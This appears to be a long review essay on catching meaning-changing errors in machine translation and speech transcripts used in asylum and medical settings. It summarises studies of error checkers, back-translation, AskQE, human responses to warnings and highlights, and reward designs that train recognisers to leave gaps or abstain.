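Critical error detection identifies translations that seriously change the meaning, regardless of style. *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa, 2026) compared models on this task for English into German, using WMT data from 2021 and 2022 and SynCED-EnDe, a balanced collection that combines planted errors with manual checks. In the 2022 test data, 951 of 17,280 translations (5.5%) had a critical error.

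A checker that never reported an error would be right 94.5% of the time on that data, so accuracy is a poor measure. Chopra and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of bad translations the checker catches and FN the number it misses. TN is the number of good translations it passes and FP the number it wrongly rejects. An MCC of 1 means the checker made no errors, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

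The language models ranged from Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters to gpt-oss with 120 billion, and included GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The researchers compared them with encoders, which are usually smaller models that classify text rather than generate it. They also fine-tuned three of the language models on about 170,000 translations from the same three sources.

| Checker | WMT 2021 | WMT 2022 | SynCED-EnDe |
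|---|---|---|---|
| Best encoder | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Best language model without fine-tuning | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

Larger models did not always score higher, although Chopra and colleagues conclude that they do consistently better. On the 2022 data, without examples or fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.11 and the 70-billion version scored 0.62, but the smaller gpt-oss scored 0.24 and the larger one 0.23. Training on the task mattered more than size. On the same data, the fine-tuned 8-billion Llama beat every larger model that had only received instructions.

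The 2021 column is the most worrying for asylum or medical work. Chopra and colleagues attribute its low scores to subtler changes in meaning. A checker can score 0.97 on one collection and 0.42 on another in the same two languages, so a high score on obvious errors doesn't show that it would catch "keep" used for "hold".

The researchers' detailed instructions for these models list names, numbers, negation and safety risks, which cover much of what makes words pivotal. But the researchers also told the models to report an error only with clear evidence, and to answer "no error" if uncertain. That is the wrong default for pivotal words, which can be worth checking even when an error is unlikely. An office could reverse this default, but that would produce more false alarms.

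These checkers assess a sentence as a whole and don't show which word is wrong. They may still be useful on a phone with no connection, or for files that an office can't send to an outside company. *How Small Can You Go?* (2025) examines compact models for these uses.

### AskQE: asking what the translation means

Someone who can't read the translation gets little help from a marked word in it. AskQE, which Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, designed for this situation, asks the same questions about the source and the translation and compares the answers. It works in five steps:

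1. A language model lists the facts in the English source, and a smaller model removes any that contradict it.
2. A language model writes questions about the source, using those facts.
3. It answers them from the source.
4. Google Translate turns the translation back into English, and the language model answers the questions again from that text.
5. A program compares the two sets of answers.

Suppose the English record correctly reads "They did not take my brother", and an office has it translated for the applicant's Spanish-speaking lawyer. The translation reads "Se llevaron a mi hermano", which comes back as "They took my brother". AskQE might produce:

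| Question | Answer from the source | Answer from the back-translation |
|---|---|---|
| Did they take her brother? | No | Yes |
| Whose brother was it? | The applicant's | The applicant's |

The mismatch tells the English-speaking official what the translation got wrong, without requiring her to know Spanish.

AskQE can also average the similarity of the answers into a score, but the average can hide an error in a pivotal word. Its best-performing score for accept-or-reject decisions measures how many words two answers share. If the answers were "No, they did not take her brother" and "Yes, they did take her brother", they would share five words and score 0.77 out of 1, despite having opposite meanings. For pivotal words, the list of mismatched answers is safer to use than the average.

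### How well AskQE works

Ki and colleagues first tested AskQE on errors they had GPT-4o add to correct translations of COVID-19 information from English into Spanish, French, Hindi, Tagalog and Chinese. Five of the eight kinds of error were meant to be minor: misspellings, changed word order, synonyms, stronger or weaker descriptions, and added detail that the context already implied. The other three were critical: added information with a new meaning, omissions, and altered meanings.

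The best version of AskQE used Llama-3 70B to write and answer the questions. Its average word-overlap score was 0.815 for misspellings and 0.496 for altered meanings, so more severe planted errors produced lower scores. AskQE had trouble detecting changes of intensity. One example given to GPT-4o changes "fever" to "high fever". AskQE classes this change as minor, but it could affect what a patient does.

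The difference was much smaller for real mistakes. On BioMQM, a collection of biomedical translations in which professional translators had marked the errors, the average score was 0.736 when the worst error was neutral and 0.688 when it was critical. An official could not tell from a score of 0.70 whether a translation's worst error was neutral or critical.

The researchers then simulated decisions to accept or reject each BioMQM translation, without human participants. Rejection was correct if the translation contained a major or critical error. Decisions based on AskQE's word-overlap score were correct 75.75% of the time, compared with 63.77% for xCOMET's score and 68.85% for a direct comparison of the source with the back-translation.

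That lead is less impressive because a simpler version of AskQE, which rejected a translation only when more than five answers were mismatched, was right 74.19% of the time. AskQE wrote an average of only 3.4 questions per passage, so this rule must have accepted nearly everything. The 75.75% may therefore be high mainly because most of the translations were acceptable.

Ki and colleagues tested AskQE only on translations from English. An official interviewing a Spanish speaker has the opposite problem, because she can read the translation but not the source. AskQE would have to work from the Spanish, where its questions and answers may be less reliable.

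### How back-translation hides and invents errors

AskQE depends on the back-translation accurately reflecting the translation's meaning. Ki and colleagues hypothesize that a good translation system will rarely mask an error when translating back, and at worst will add errors that make AskQE too cautious. The "hold" example shows how this hypothesis could fail.

Suppose a doctor's instruction is "Hold the medicine", meaning to stop taking it, and the Spanish translation reads "Mantenga el medicamento", which tells the patient to keep taking it. "Mantenga" can mean "keep" or "hold", so the software could translate it back as "Hold the medicine". This would match the doctor's English exactly and hide a dangerous error. A correct translation, "Suspenda el medicamento", could come back as "Suspend the medicine". A strict comparison would then raise a false alarm because the answers "hold it"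 and "suspend it" differ.

In the Kansas case, back-translation happened to turn "buscar" into "find". It can also produce "search", in which case the trooper would have seen his own question and assumed the translation was correct.

Back-translation can also hide mistakes by turning damaged text into a likely sentence. This may be why planted misspellings had the highest AskQE scores. This is usually harmless, but if a misspelled drug name came back spelled correctly, the official wouldn't know that the patient's copy was wrong.

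People can back-translate more carefully than software. The translators who worked with Khoong and colleagues could write "keep" because they knew what a Spanish-speaking patient would understand. An office that relies on software could at least use a different company's system to translate the text back, since that system might not make the same mistake in reverse.

### Shared blind spots

A checker that learned from similar text may make the same mistakes as the translator. The clearest evidence comes from translation systems whose developers used a checker's scores in training. This training teaches a system to avoid errors that lower its score, but not errors the checker misses. When Lavie and colleagues removed systems that might have been trained this way, several checkers' scores agreed better with human ratings. The change was clearest for COMET, a widely used family of scoring models,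 and tiny for GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.

Using several different models as checkers helps a little. In the Russian experiment, a single GPT-5.4 checker found 74.7% of the serious errors. Combining the results of three runs that differed only in their random choices raised this to 78.7%, and combining results from three companies' models raised it to 82%. Adding two more models raised it to 84.3% but also produced more false alarms. These results suggest that different models miss somewhat different errors. They don't show whether a checker is worse at finding errors made by a translator from its own model family. Researchers could test this by pairing each translator with checkers from several families and counting the errors each checker missed.

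Languages with little training data are a bigger problem, because the translator and the checker may both have had too little training in them. Lavie and colleagues tested whether checkers could spot translations that a human annotator had scored below 10 out of 100, often because they were in the wrong language, dialect or script. For Bhojpuri, spoken in India and Nepal, a second annotator had an F1 of 78%, the best checker 67% and GPT-4.1 39%. The researchers chose each checker's threshold to give its best result on this same data, so the checkers would probably do worse in a hospital. A checker that can miss a translation in the wrong language is also unlikely to reliably catch an error in one word, such as "not".

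Popov and colleagues didn't test any language with so little data. A hospital translating into Somali or an asylum office working in Pashto therefore can't assume the Russian result applies, and should check a sample with a qualified translator.

### Checkers that can hear

Suppose a transcript leaves out a "not" and reads "They did take my brother", and software translates it accurately. A text checker will find no error, and AskQE will get the same answer from the transcript and the translation, so a checker needs the recording to find the mistake.

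*Automatic Labelling of Speech Translation Errors* (Macháček, Züfle and Klejch, 2026) compared xCOMET, which read an automatic transcript, with Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that can also process audio. The test material was a Czech debate translated into English and an English talk translated into Czech, German and Hebrew. Three volunteers marked the errors and were asked to label an error critical if it changed the meaning and the listener couldn't correct it. A wrong name that a knowledgeable listener could work out therefore counted as minor.

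For English into Czech, xCOMET had an F1 of 38.7%, against 71.9% for the same volunteer marking the recording again a month later. About half of all the marked errors involved a mistake in the transcript. The researchers compared the checkers on these errors and on errors that arose only in translation, giving half credit for a correct mark with the wrong severity:

| Checker | Transcript was wrong | Transcript was right |
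|---|---|---|
| xCOMET, transcript only | 10.8% | 10.0% |
| Qwen, transcript only | 11.8% | 7.0% |
| Qwen, audio only | 13.1% | 7.0% |
| Qwen, audio and transcript | 13.0% | 8.8% |

Macháček and colleagues conclude that a checker for speech translation needs the audio. Their reasoning is sound, but these differences are small and come from 32 minutes of annotated speech. Even with the audio, Qwen found or correctly placed few of the errors. A newer model might do better, but a faint "not" could be as hard for a checker to detect as it was for the recogniser.

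In the Hebrew tests, xCOMET marked almost nothing when it worked from the automatic transcript, and its F1 was 1.8% when severity was ignored. The researchers suspect that it was trained on little Hebrew. An official might take an unmarked page for an accurate translation. The software should display a warning when it has no tested checker for a language, because a lack of marks is evidence of accuracy only if the checker usually finds errors in that language.

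## Experiments on how people respond to warnings

Flagging a wrong word prevents harm only if someone acts on the warning. Researchers have tested warnings on doctors, professional translators, students and members of the public. The results depend heavily on the form of the warning and on which language the person can read.

### Doctors deciding what to hand a patient

Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, asked 65 doctors who knew no Chinese whether they would give a machine translation to a patient who read only Chinese. The researchers took 28 sentences from six real emergency department discharge instructions, favouring sentences that were complex or contained words with several meanings, and translated them with Google Translate. Three bilingual doctors judged 13 of the translations inadequate and nine at least moderately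 risky.

The 65 doctors first judged every sentence without help. Then 35 of them judged the same sentences again with a back-translation from Google Translate, and the other 30 did so with a quality label from COMET-QE, a quality estimation (QE) model. The label described the translation as consistent with the source, retaining most of its meaning, or preserving only some of it.

The main measure was confidence-weighted accuracy. Each doctor rated her confidence in each decision, c, from 1 to 5, and her score was the average over all sentences of

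+c/5 if the decision was right, −c/5 if it was wrong

Doctors lose more points for a wrong answer when they are very sure of it than when they are hesitant. The published scores appear to be multiplied by 100. Quality labels raised the average score from 11.2 to 19.6. In the other group, back-translation barely changed the average, from 7.9 to 8.6. Both groups saw the sentences twice, so practice alone probably doesn't explain the gain from labels.

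For dangerous errors, the result was the opposite:

| Instruction | Clinical risk | Correct with back-translation | Correct with label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis and three drugs to take | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Two antibiotics, with doses | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons drained the patient's knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Cause of the patient's fainting | Moderate | 80% | 23% |

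Labels scored higher overall because they helped doctors recognise good translations, but back-translation was better for recognising bad ones. In the overall score, withholding a harmless sentence counts as much as handing over a dangerous one. A hospital with an interpreter close by can tolerate some false alarms, so it would probably do better with back-translation.

### How a reassuring label does harm

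COMET-QE labelled two of the nine risky translations "consistent" and another five as retaining most of the meaning. Those five included both high-risk translations. Of the doctors who saw these labels, 47% would have handed over the one about the antibiotics and 63% the one about the knee. The life-threatening translation got the lowest label, and 80% withheld it. The doctors seem to have followed the labels, which worked well when the labels were right.

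A translation can keep most of a sentence's meaning and still be dangerous, for example if only the dose is wrong. A reassuring label then gives the doctor a reason to stop checking. With a back-translation, she can read the result in English and use her medical knowledge to decide which differences from the original matter.

The doctors nevertheless preferred the labels. Those with labels rated how confident they would be using their tool at work at 2.6 out of 5, compared with 1.6 for those with back-translations. A hospital that chose by asking its staff could pick the tool that lets more dangerous errors through.

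COMET-QE dates from 2021, and a newer checker would probably mislabel fewer sentences. Back-translation has a weaker record elsewhere. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on checking manuals for farm machinery, reports that in an earlier study back-translation made 52 users more confident but did not improve their translations. That study was about booking a hotel room, so its users may have had less expertise to help them compare the texts than doctors reading about antibiotics.

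### Four kinds of help for people who can't read the translation

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, asked 73 English speakers in the United States who knew little Spanish to judge Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance. Each participant saw 20 pieces of guidance with their translations and decided whether each translation was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour. Bilingual annotators had judged ten of the translations safe and ten in need of review.

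Participants decided first without help and then with one of four aids. Some saw the Spanish words that the error checker xCOMET had marked, coloured by severity. Others got a short explanation by Llama-3 70B, a back-translation, or a table of AskQE's questions with answers from the source and from the back-translation.

| Aid | Final decisions correct | Changed from right to wrong | Stayed wrong | Mental burden (1–7) |
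|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured words | 64.7% | 10.0% | 25.6% | 4.94 |
| Explanation | 69.3% | 13.3% | 18.1% | 4.06 |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% | 21.1% | 4.06 |
| Question table | 76.5% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 4.00 |

All the aids except the coloured words significantly improved accuracy. The coloured words were in Spanish, so participants could see where the checker had found a problem but not what the problem was. When xCOMET found nothing, the screen showed a message that the AI had detected no errors, another reassuring label.

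Explanations led the most people to abandon correct decisions, yet participants rated them just as helpful as the question table. An explanation is a fluent paragraph that gives a verdict, which is easy to accept. With the question table, the reader has to compare the two answers and decide whether the difference matters.

The question table's true advantage may be smaller than its measured lead. Its lead over back-translation could be due to chance. Its users had also done better than the coloured-word group before they saw any aid, and about half of the final gap in confidence-weighted accuracy between the two groups was already present then. The errors came from the same set of planted mistakes that the researchers had used to test AskQE, and real mistakes may produce fewer clear mismatches.

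A person can answer the questions instead of a model. In *Ouvia* (Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues, 2026), 174 English speakers recorded requests about health or everyday matters, which software translated into Portuguese. A Portuguese speaker then answered questions about each translation, and a bilingual checker marked the answers. The English speakers rated how usable the translation was before and after learning which answers were wrong.

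Once they knew, the average rating from native Hindi speakers, who had the worst translations, dropped from 3.76 to 3.35 out of 5, and the average from white Americans dropped from 4.06 to 3.87. People had therefore overrated translations they couldn't read, and they overrated the worst translations the most. The study measured opinions in a role-play, not decisions, but a doctor could use the same idea by asking the patient how many tablets she is going to take.

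### Reading only the translation

Asylum officials usually read only the translation. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington, D.C., in this position. The visitors received no warnings. They read Spanish messages, with English translations, from a fictional woman who had lost something in the museum, and chose which of two pictures showed where she had been.

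One message said that she had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, which suggested a picture of a decorated floor. The translation read "Write letters and signs of many languages", which suggested a picture of a wall of sticky notes. The verb was pivotal because a reader would choose a different picture depending on its translation.

When the translation contained an error like this, visitors with little or no Spanish chose the wrong picture more often, but visitors with good Spanish did not. The type of error made no significant difference to how confident people felt, so those it misled had no sense that something was wrong. After losing points, some visitors began comparing the Spanish with the English, but this didn't help those without good Spanish.

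Xiao and colleagues conclude that people relied on faulty translations mainly because they could not evaluate them, not because they assumed the translations were right. A general notice that machine translation makes mistakes would therefore be of little use to such readers, because they need to know which word to doubt and whom to ask.

*Generative AI translations in high-stakes emergency messaging* (2026) reports a similar failure on a more serious subject. An AI translated "doorway" into Spanish as "puerta", the ordinary word for a door, and most of the Spanish participants then chose the wrong action. Only 13% revised the translation, probably because the others didn't see a problem. A dictionary would support "puerta", much as it would support "buscar" in the Kansas search.

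The Spanish language group trusted ChatGPT's revisions less than the Chinese group did, and the experiment moved the two groups' opinions of AI in opposite directions. A warning that suits one group of users may therefore be too weak or too strong for another.

### Underlined words in transcripts

Marks on words should work better when the reader knows the language. *On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition* (Vertanen and Kristensson, 2008) tested this with 16 volunteers, who dictated short newspaper passages and then clicked on the recogniser's mistakes. In half the trials, the software underlined doubtful words in red, with a stronger colour for lower confidence, and left an underlined gap where it detected a possible missing word. A gap like this could have shown that the asylum applicant's "not" was missing.

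Volunteers found 84% of the errors with underlining and 81% without, a difference that could easily be chance. That average concealed two larger effects:

| Errors | Found without underlining | Found with underlining |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence, visibly underlined | 81% | 92% |
| High confidence, not visibly underlined | 82% | 71% |

The gain on underlined errors was statistically significant. The loss on errors that were not underlined was not significant (p = 0.085), but it is large enough to worry about. If both effects are real, they cancel out when the software underlines half of the errors. If a detector caught fewer than half, as many of those tested on speech do, the reader would find fewer errors than without underlining.

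The recogniser in that study is long obsolete, but a test of modern speech recognition is consistent with the same calculation. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025) compared the confidence scores of nine speech recognition services. Even with the best threshold for each transcript, the scores flagged an average of only 36% to 64% of the errors, depending on the service. About half of the flagged words were errors.

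They then had 36 German speakers correct Whisper transcripts while the recordings played, with no option to pause or replay. Participants reduced the word error rate (WER) by 47% with no underlining, by 48% when about 4% of the words were underlined, and by 45% when 13% to 21% were. The differences between these conditions were not significant. An official who can stop and replay a doubtful passage might benefit more from the underlining.

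### Professional translators and planted errors

*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) separated harmless errors from serious ones, which neither transcript study did. Professional translators corrected machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian and Dutch. Of the project's 42 translators, 24 did the main task, with three per language in each of four conditions.

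One group saw no highlights. A second saw highlights on words that xCOMET flagged as errors, and a third saw them on words where the translation model's uncertainty was high. The last group saw highlights on words that at least two of three professionals had changed earlier, which is close to the best any checker could do.

The researchers planted 13 critical errors in the texts. For one error, they removed the "no" from a Dutch sentence reporting no significant differences between groups, and for another, they replaced the name of an enzyme. Translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of these errors than translators without them. The highlights based on the model's own uncertainty covered all 13 errors in both languages.

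This is the most direct evidence that marking words helps people catch pivotal errors, but it is limited. Each condition had only six translators, and the researchers planted the errors after the model had produced its text, so the model's uncertainty may have been higher for these words than for its own mistakes.

Average quality ratings barely showed the benefit, and most translators said the highlights hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. Evaluators who measured only average quality and user satisfaction could therefore have rejected a tool that was helping translators catch dropped negatives.

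Highlights didn't make people consistently faster either. On medical texts, two-thirds of the translators who had used highlights worked more slowly with them than without, some taking twice as long. On social media posts, the same proportion worked faster. Sarti and colleagues suggest that the highlights in medical texts led translators to check terminology, while those in social media posts often marked style problems that were quick to fix. The extra time might be worthwhile in a hospital.

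### Alarm fatigue

People who see many false alarms tend to stop responding to warnings. The transcript experiment provides some evidence of this. With light underlining, the odds that participants changed a word were 2.6 times as high if it was underlined. With heavy underlining, there was no reliable difference between underlined words and others. Of the sixteen participants who commented on the marks, ten found them irritating and seven said they had started to ignore them.

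Some of the professional translators did the same. One described "disregarding the highlights to focus on checking each sentence", because the highlights had missed errors. False alarms were common even in the best case, when the highlights marked words that earlier professionals had changed. Translators shown those highlights altered only 37% of the highlighted text in Italian and 26% in Dutch.

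There is also some evidence that people don't react to every mark. Volunteers in Vertanen and Kristensson's experiment made slightly fewer wrong clicks with underlining than without, although the researchers had worried that people would click on all the underlined words just to clear the screen.

These experiments were short. Kuhn and colleagues used three recordings of three minutes each, and the translators' main task took place over two weeks. Nobody has followed users long enough to find out whether a caseworker who sees false flags every day for a year would stop noticing them or learn which kinds deserve attention.

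### Trust in unmarked words

Missed errors may be a bigger danger than false alarms, because marking some passages can make the rest look as if someone has checked it. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for marking doubtful passages in AI answers, warns that readers may reasonably draw this conclusion and that the risk is greatest for errors a model repeats with confidence.

The drop from 82% to 71% in the 2008 study is the clearest sign that this happens. The translators' results are mixed. The published edit rates imply that Dutch translators with highlights changed 6% to 8% of the unhighlighted text. Those without highlights changed 11% or 12% of the same passages. The highlights seem to have drawn attention away from the rest of the text.

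In Italian, the opposite happened. Translators with highlights changed 8% to 14% of the unhighlighted text, compared with 3% or 4% for those without. The highlights may have made them more suspicious of the whole translation. Each group had three people, so the difference could also reflect personal habits, and many of the edits concerned style. Still, the result shows that highlighting some words doesn't always make people trust the rest more.

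Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, found another sign of misplaced trust in a larger experiment that didn't involve translation. They showed 192 people GPT-4o-mini's answers to eight hard medical questions, and half of the answers were wrong. Some participants saw only the answer. Others also saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or red shading on doubtful words.

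Participants who saw shaded words agreed with the model more often, possibly because a few red words made the others look reliable. The two kinds of score lowered people's confidence in their own answers without raising agreement, and scores for each step also led them to check less on the web. No signal reliably improved accuracy. The signals differed in how they estimated uncertainty as well as in how they displayed it, so the experiment can't show whether colour itself caused the higher agreement.

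A system could counter the effect by displaying a notice of what it hasn't checked. Kuhn and colleagues told their participants that unmarked words might be wrong, which may be one reason that underlining did no measurable harm. But people can easily forget an instruction given at the start of a session by the time they reach page 40 of an interview.

### Untested signals and untested people

These experiments did not test several promising ways to flag doubtful words. None compared a printed alternative, as in "They did [not?] take my brother", with a neutral gap. This matters because a printed guess can change what an official hears when she plays the recording. The experiments also did not measure whether people give better answers when software asks them about a doubtful word.

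Warnings can also be given through sound for people who can't read, such as the Brazilian asylum seeker who dictated his claim to a tablet. *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (2024) tried four ways of altering the spoken playback of a transcript to signal low confidence. Each one altered the whole result, so a listener would still have to work out which word was in doubt. The paper suggests changing the sound of single words as a next step.

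Only the doctors in the discharge study made judgments close to those of their real jobs in a high-stakes setting, and they made them in a survey. The researchers told them to assume that an interpreter had already explained the instructions to the patient, and to ignore legal risk. A doctor at the end of a night shift can't rely on an interpreter having done so, and doesn't have time to consider 28 sentences one by one.

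None of these experiments tested patients reading their own flagged instructions, asylum applicants checking a transcript, or caseworkers, judges and police officers basing decisions on one. The museum visitors came closest to an official reading a translation, but they saw no warnings. Ki and colleagues note that their aids would need to change for people who read only the target language, and that back-translation would no longer be suitable.

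An experiment with caseworkers would also have to measure how flags affect applicants. An official might read "[unclear]" as a reason to ask again, or as a sign that the applicant was mumbling or evasive. Applicants with unfamiliar accents or hesitant speech would often have the most flags. If officials hold the flags against them, a system that correctly marks every doubtful word could still make their claims less likely to succeed.

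## Training models to mark doubt or ask

Most flags in these experiments came from scores or checkers that researchers added to a finished system. Developers can also train the system itself to leave a gap when it is unsure, write nothing for noise, or ask the speaker to repeat a phrase.

### A score that allows gaps

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *RAS*, added one token to Whisper's vocabulary, a placeholder for speech the model can't make out. They then needed a score that ranks a gap below a right word but above a wrong one. Their Reliability-Aware Score (RAS) is

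RAS = (correct words − weighted errors) / words spoken

Each wrong, missing or inserted word adds 1 to the weighted errors. A placeholder adds a smaller amount, α, for every spoken word it covers, or α once if it covers none. A perfect transcript scores 1.

To set α, the researchers ran a listening test with clips of medical speech and meetings. For each clip, participants saw the correct transcript and two simulated outputs, and chose the output they considered more reliable. One output contained errors, while the other replaced those errors with gaps and also hid a few correct words. The 42 participants gave 980 usable judgements. The value of α that best fitted them was 0.5064, so a gap counts about half as much as a wrong word.

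At that value, if the asylum applicant said "They did not take my brother", then "They did take my brother" scores 0.67, and the same sentence with a gap in place of "not" scores 0.75.

The participants could see which words were wrong, but an official reading a transcript can't. They also judged whole transcripts without having to make a decision based on them, so α averages over trivial and dangerous errors. At the fitted value, the two versions differed by only 0.046 on average, which implies that participants split almost evenly between them.

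### Learning from its own mistakes

Huang and colleagues ran Whisper-Tiny, the smallest version of Whisper, on recordings with known transcripts. They replaced the errors in its output with placeholders and also put placeholders where it had left out words. They then trained the model to produce these edited transcripts.

If the model had written "They did take my brother", the training text would read "They did [gap] take my brother". This teaches the model to mark missing words, which confidence scores for individual words can't do.

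The second stage trained Whisper-Tiny with reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight transcripts of each recording, with each transcript's RAS as its reward, and training made the higher-scoring transcripts more likely.

| System | Clean English audiobooks | Mixed English and Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper-Tiny | 0.860 | −0.109 |
| Whisper-Tiny, gaps where confidence is low | 0.865 | −0.065 |
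| After the first training stage | 0.870 | 0.405 |
| After both stages | 0.881 | 0.479 |
| Whisper-Tiny, every error replaced by a gap | 0.903 | 0.377 |

The last row relies on the correct transcripts, so it shows what perfectly placed gaps would achieve. On clean audiobooks, they would have raised the score by 0.043. Thresholding the confidence scores raised it by 0.005, and training raised it by 0.021, about half of the possible gain. Training helped more in noise, raising the score by 0.266 when the noise was as loud as the speech.

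The most impressive-looking result, for mixed English and Mandarin, is also the hardest to interpret. The trained model scored better than perfectly placed gaps, which was possible only because it also recognised more words correctly (74%, up from 59% before training). Ordinary training on the same recordings would probably have improved recognition too, but Huang and colleagues didn't include a model trained that way, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from learning to leave gaps.

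Whisper-Tiny also makes far more mistakes than the large recognisers that most offices would choose. A better model has fewer errors to replace, and those that remain may be harder for it to detect.

### What the reward favours

The formula implies how sure a model should be before it writes a word. What follows is a calculation from the formula, not a finding of Huang and colleagues. A right word earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and a gap loses 0.506. If the model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing pays when

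p − (1 − p) > −0.506

which means whenever p is above about 25%. A model that is 60% sure a doctor said "fifteen" and not "fifty" should write "fifteen".

Suppose a wrong pivotal word costs W instead of 1. Guessing then pays when

p > (W − 0.506) / (W + 1)

At W = 50 the threshold is about 97%, so the model should leave a gap for the dose.

The applicant's "not" exposes another problem. Suppose the recogniser gives a 43% chance that she said it and a 57% chance that she didn't. Before dividing by the length of the sentence, the expected scores are:

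| Text | Every error costs 1 | An error on "not" costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| "They did take" | −0.43 | −21.5 |
| "They did not take" | −0.14 | −28.1 |
| "They did [gap] take" | −0.51 | −0.51 |

With equal costs, the best choice is to write "not", even though she probably didn't say it, because a correct word earns a point and a correct omission earns nothing. When the only doubt is whether someone said one particular word, the original reward never favours a gap. At a cost of 50, a gap is best whenever the chance that she said "not" is between about 1% and 97%.

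Huang and colleagues' results are consistent with a reward that encourages guessing. On mixed English and Mandarin, reinforcement learning raised the share of correct words from 65% to 74%, but the penalty for errors and gaps also rose, from 0.247 to 0.294. They explain that the model had learned to replace some gaps with guesses, which were right often enough to be worthwhile. Filling gaps this way is reasonable in subtitles, but not when the missing word is a drug dose.

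### Training a recogniser to stay silent

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper-Aware LLM*, trained a recogniser to write nothing when nobody is speaking. The title refers to whispered speech, not OpenAI's Whisper. Such speech has no pitch and sounds much like noise, so a recogniser sensitive enough to detect it may also transcribe a machine's hum as words.

The system adds a small module to Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio model to estimate how reliable the sound is at each moment. The module was trained to predict the pitch of the voice and fill in hidden parts of the signal, using material that included 1,000 hours of pure noise. It then steered the language model away from unreliable moments and gave it a summary of the overall sound quality. The full system's training data included 200 hours of noise.

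The resulting recogniser wrote text for 4.5% of 1,000 noise clips, compared with 25.2% to 35.5% for four other systems. Its word error rate (WER) on clean audiobooks was 1.91%, almost the same as Whisper large-v3's 1.86%, and on whispered speech it had the lowest error rates of the systems compared. These results are better than those of the earlier Whisper adjustments, which reduced invented text partly by deleting real speech.

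Xu and colleagues mainly credit the summary of sound quality for the low rate, but they tested the separate parts only for accuracy on whispered speech. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether that summary, the rest of the module or the noise recordings lowered the rate. Some test clips also contained very faint speech under heavy noise, for which the right output was no text. Xu and colleagues didn't measure how often the recogniser drops a faint word that a careful listener could make out, such as the applicant's "not".

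An official reading the transcript also can't tell a pause from a phrase that the recogniser left out. For case files, a placeholder is therefore safer wherever somebody may have spoken.

### Rewards for "I don't know"

Researchers have done much more work on training language models to decline questions. The usual reward is +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. A model that maximised this reward would answer only when its chance of being right was above λ/(1 + λ). In TruthRL, a well-known method, λ is 1, so the threshold is 50%.

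Mohamadi and colleagues tested other values of λ in a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. On difficult maths problems, a model trained with λ = 0 answered 11.4% of questions wrongly and almost never abstained. With λ = 10, it answered 2.75% wrongly and abstained on 34%. They found a similar trade-off on medical exam questions, including a set they hadn't used in training.

Training was less stable with high penalties. On logic puzzles, the model trained with λ = 10 abstained on 97% of the easy ones early in training, but this later fell to about 10%. The model trained with λ = 20 ended up abstaining on every puzzle. This is worrying for pivotal words, since the calculation for the dose used a penalty of 50.

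Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how this collapse can happen. If the training questions are so hard that answering all of them loses points on average, training pushes the model to abstain even on questions it can answer. Developers usually add a term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour. But as answers become rare, the reward has less effect because there are fewer answers to learn from, and the pull weakens at the same rate. The average reward still rises towards zero, so the collapse looks like progress on the training curve.

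The researchers produced this collapse in a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. On 500 questions it could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When they forced it to answer, it was still right at least 94% of the time. The collapse didn't happen when they removed the reward signal from the hard questions. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, collapsed just as fast and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

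A recogniser trained with heavy penalties on pivotal words could meet the same condition. If it gets 95% of them right and each error carries a penalty of 50, writing them all scores an average of −1.55 per word, while leaving a gap for all of them scores −0.51. It might then learn to leave a gap for every "not", however clear. Che and colleagues tested answers to factual questions, not gaps in transcripts, so this is an unconfirmed risk to check for.

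### When training cancels the penalty

The type of reinforcement learning also matters. Huang and colleagues used GRPO, which compares each output's score with the scores of other outputs for the same recording, then divides the difference by the spread of those scores. Che and colleagues show that when answers are rare, this division gives every penalty the same effect as a penalty of 1.

The same arithmetic applies to transcripts. If seven of the eight get the same score and the eighth gets a pivotal word wrong, the eighth's adjusted score is about −2.6 whether the penalty for the error is 1 or 50. A developer could therefore raise the penalty and see little change in the model. Mohamadi and colleagues used a variant that doesn't divide by the spread, which is probably a better starting point when the reward penalizes some errors more than others.

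### Keeping the decision outside the model

A developer can instead train a model to give the best answer it can and use a separate program to decide whether to show it. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with TruthRL on three models and three sets of factual questions.

Researchers found that TruthRL's advantage over a simple confidence filter came mostly from better answers. When the filter used semantic entropy, about 84% of the answers it withheld were wrong, the same share as for TruthRL. They then trained the models for accuracy alone and added a small detector that reads each model's internal activity. This combination had an average error rate 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's when both answered the same number of questions, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons.

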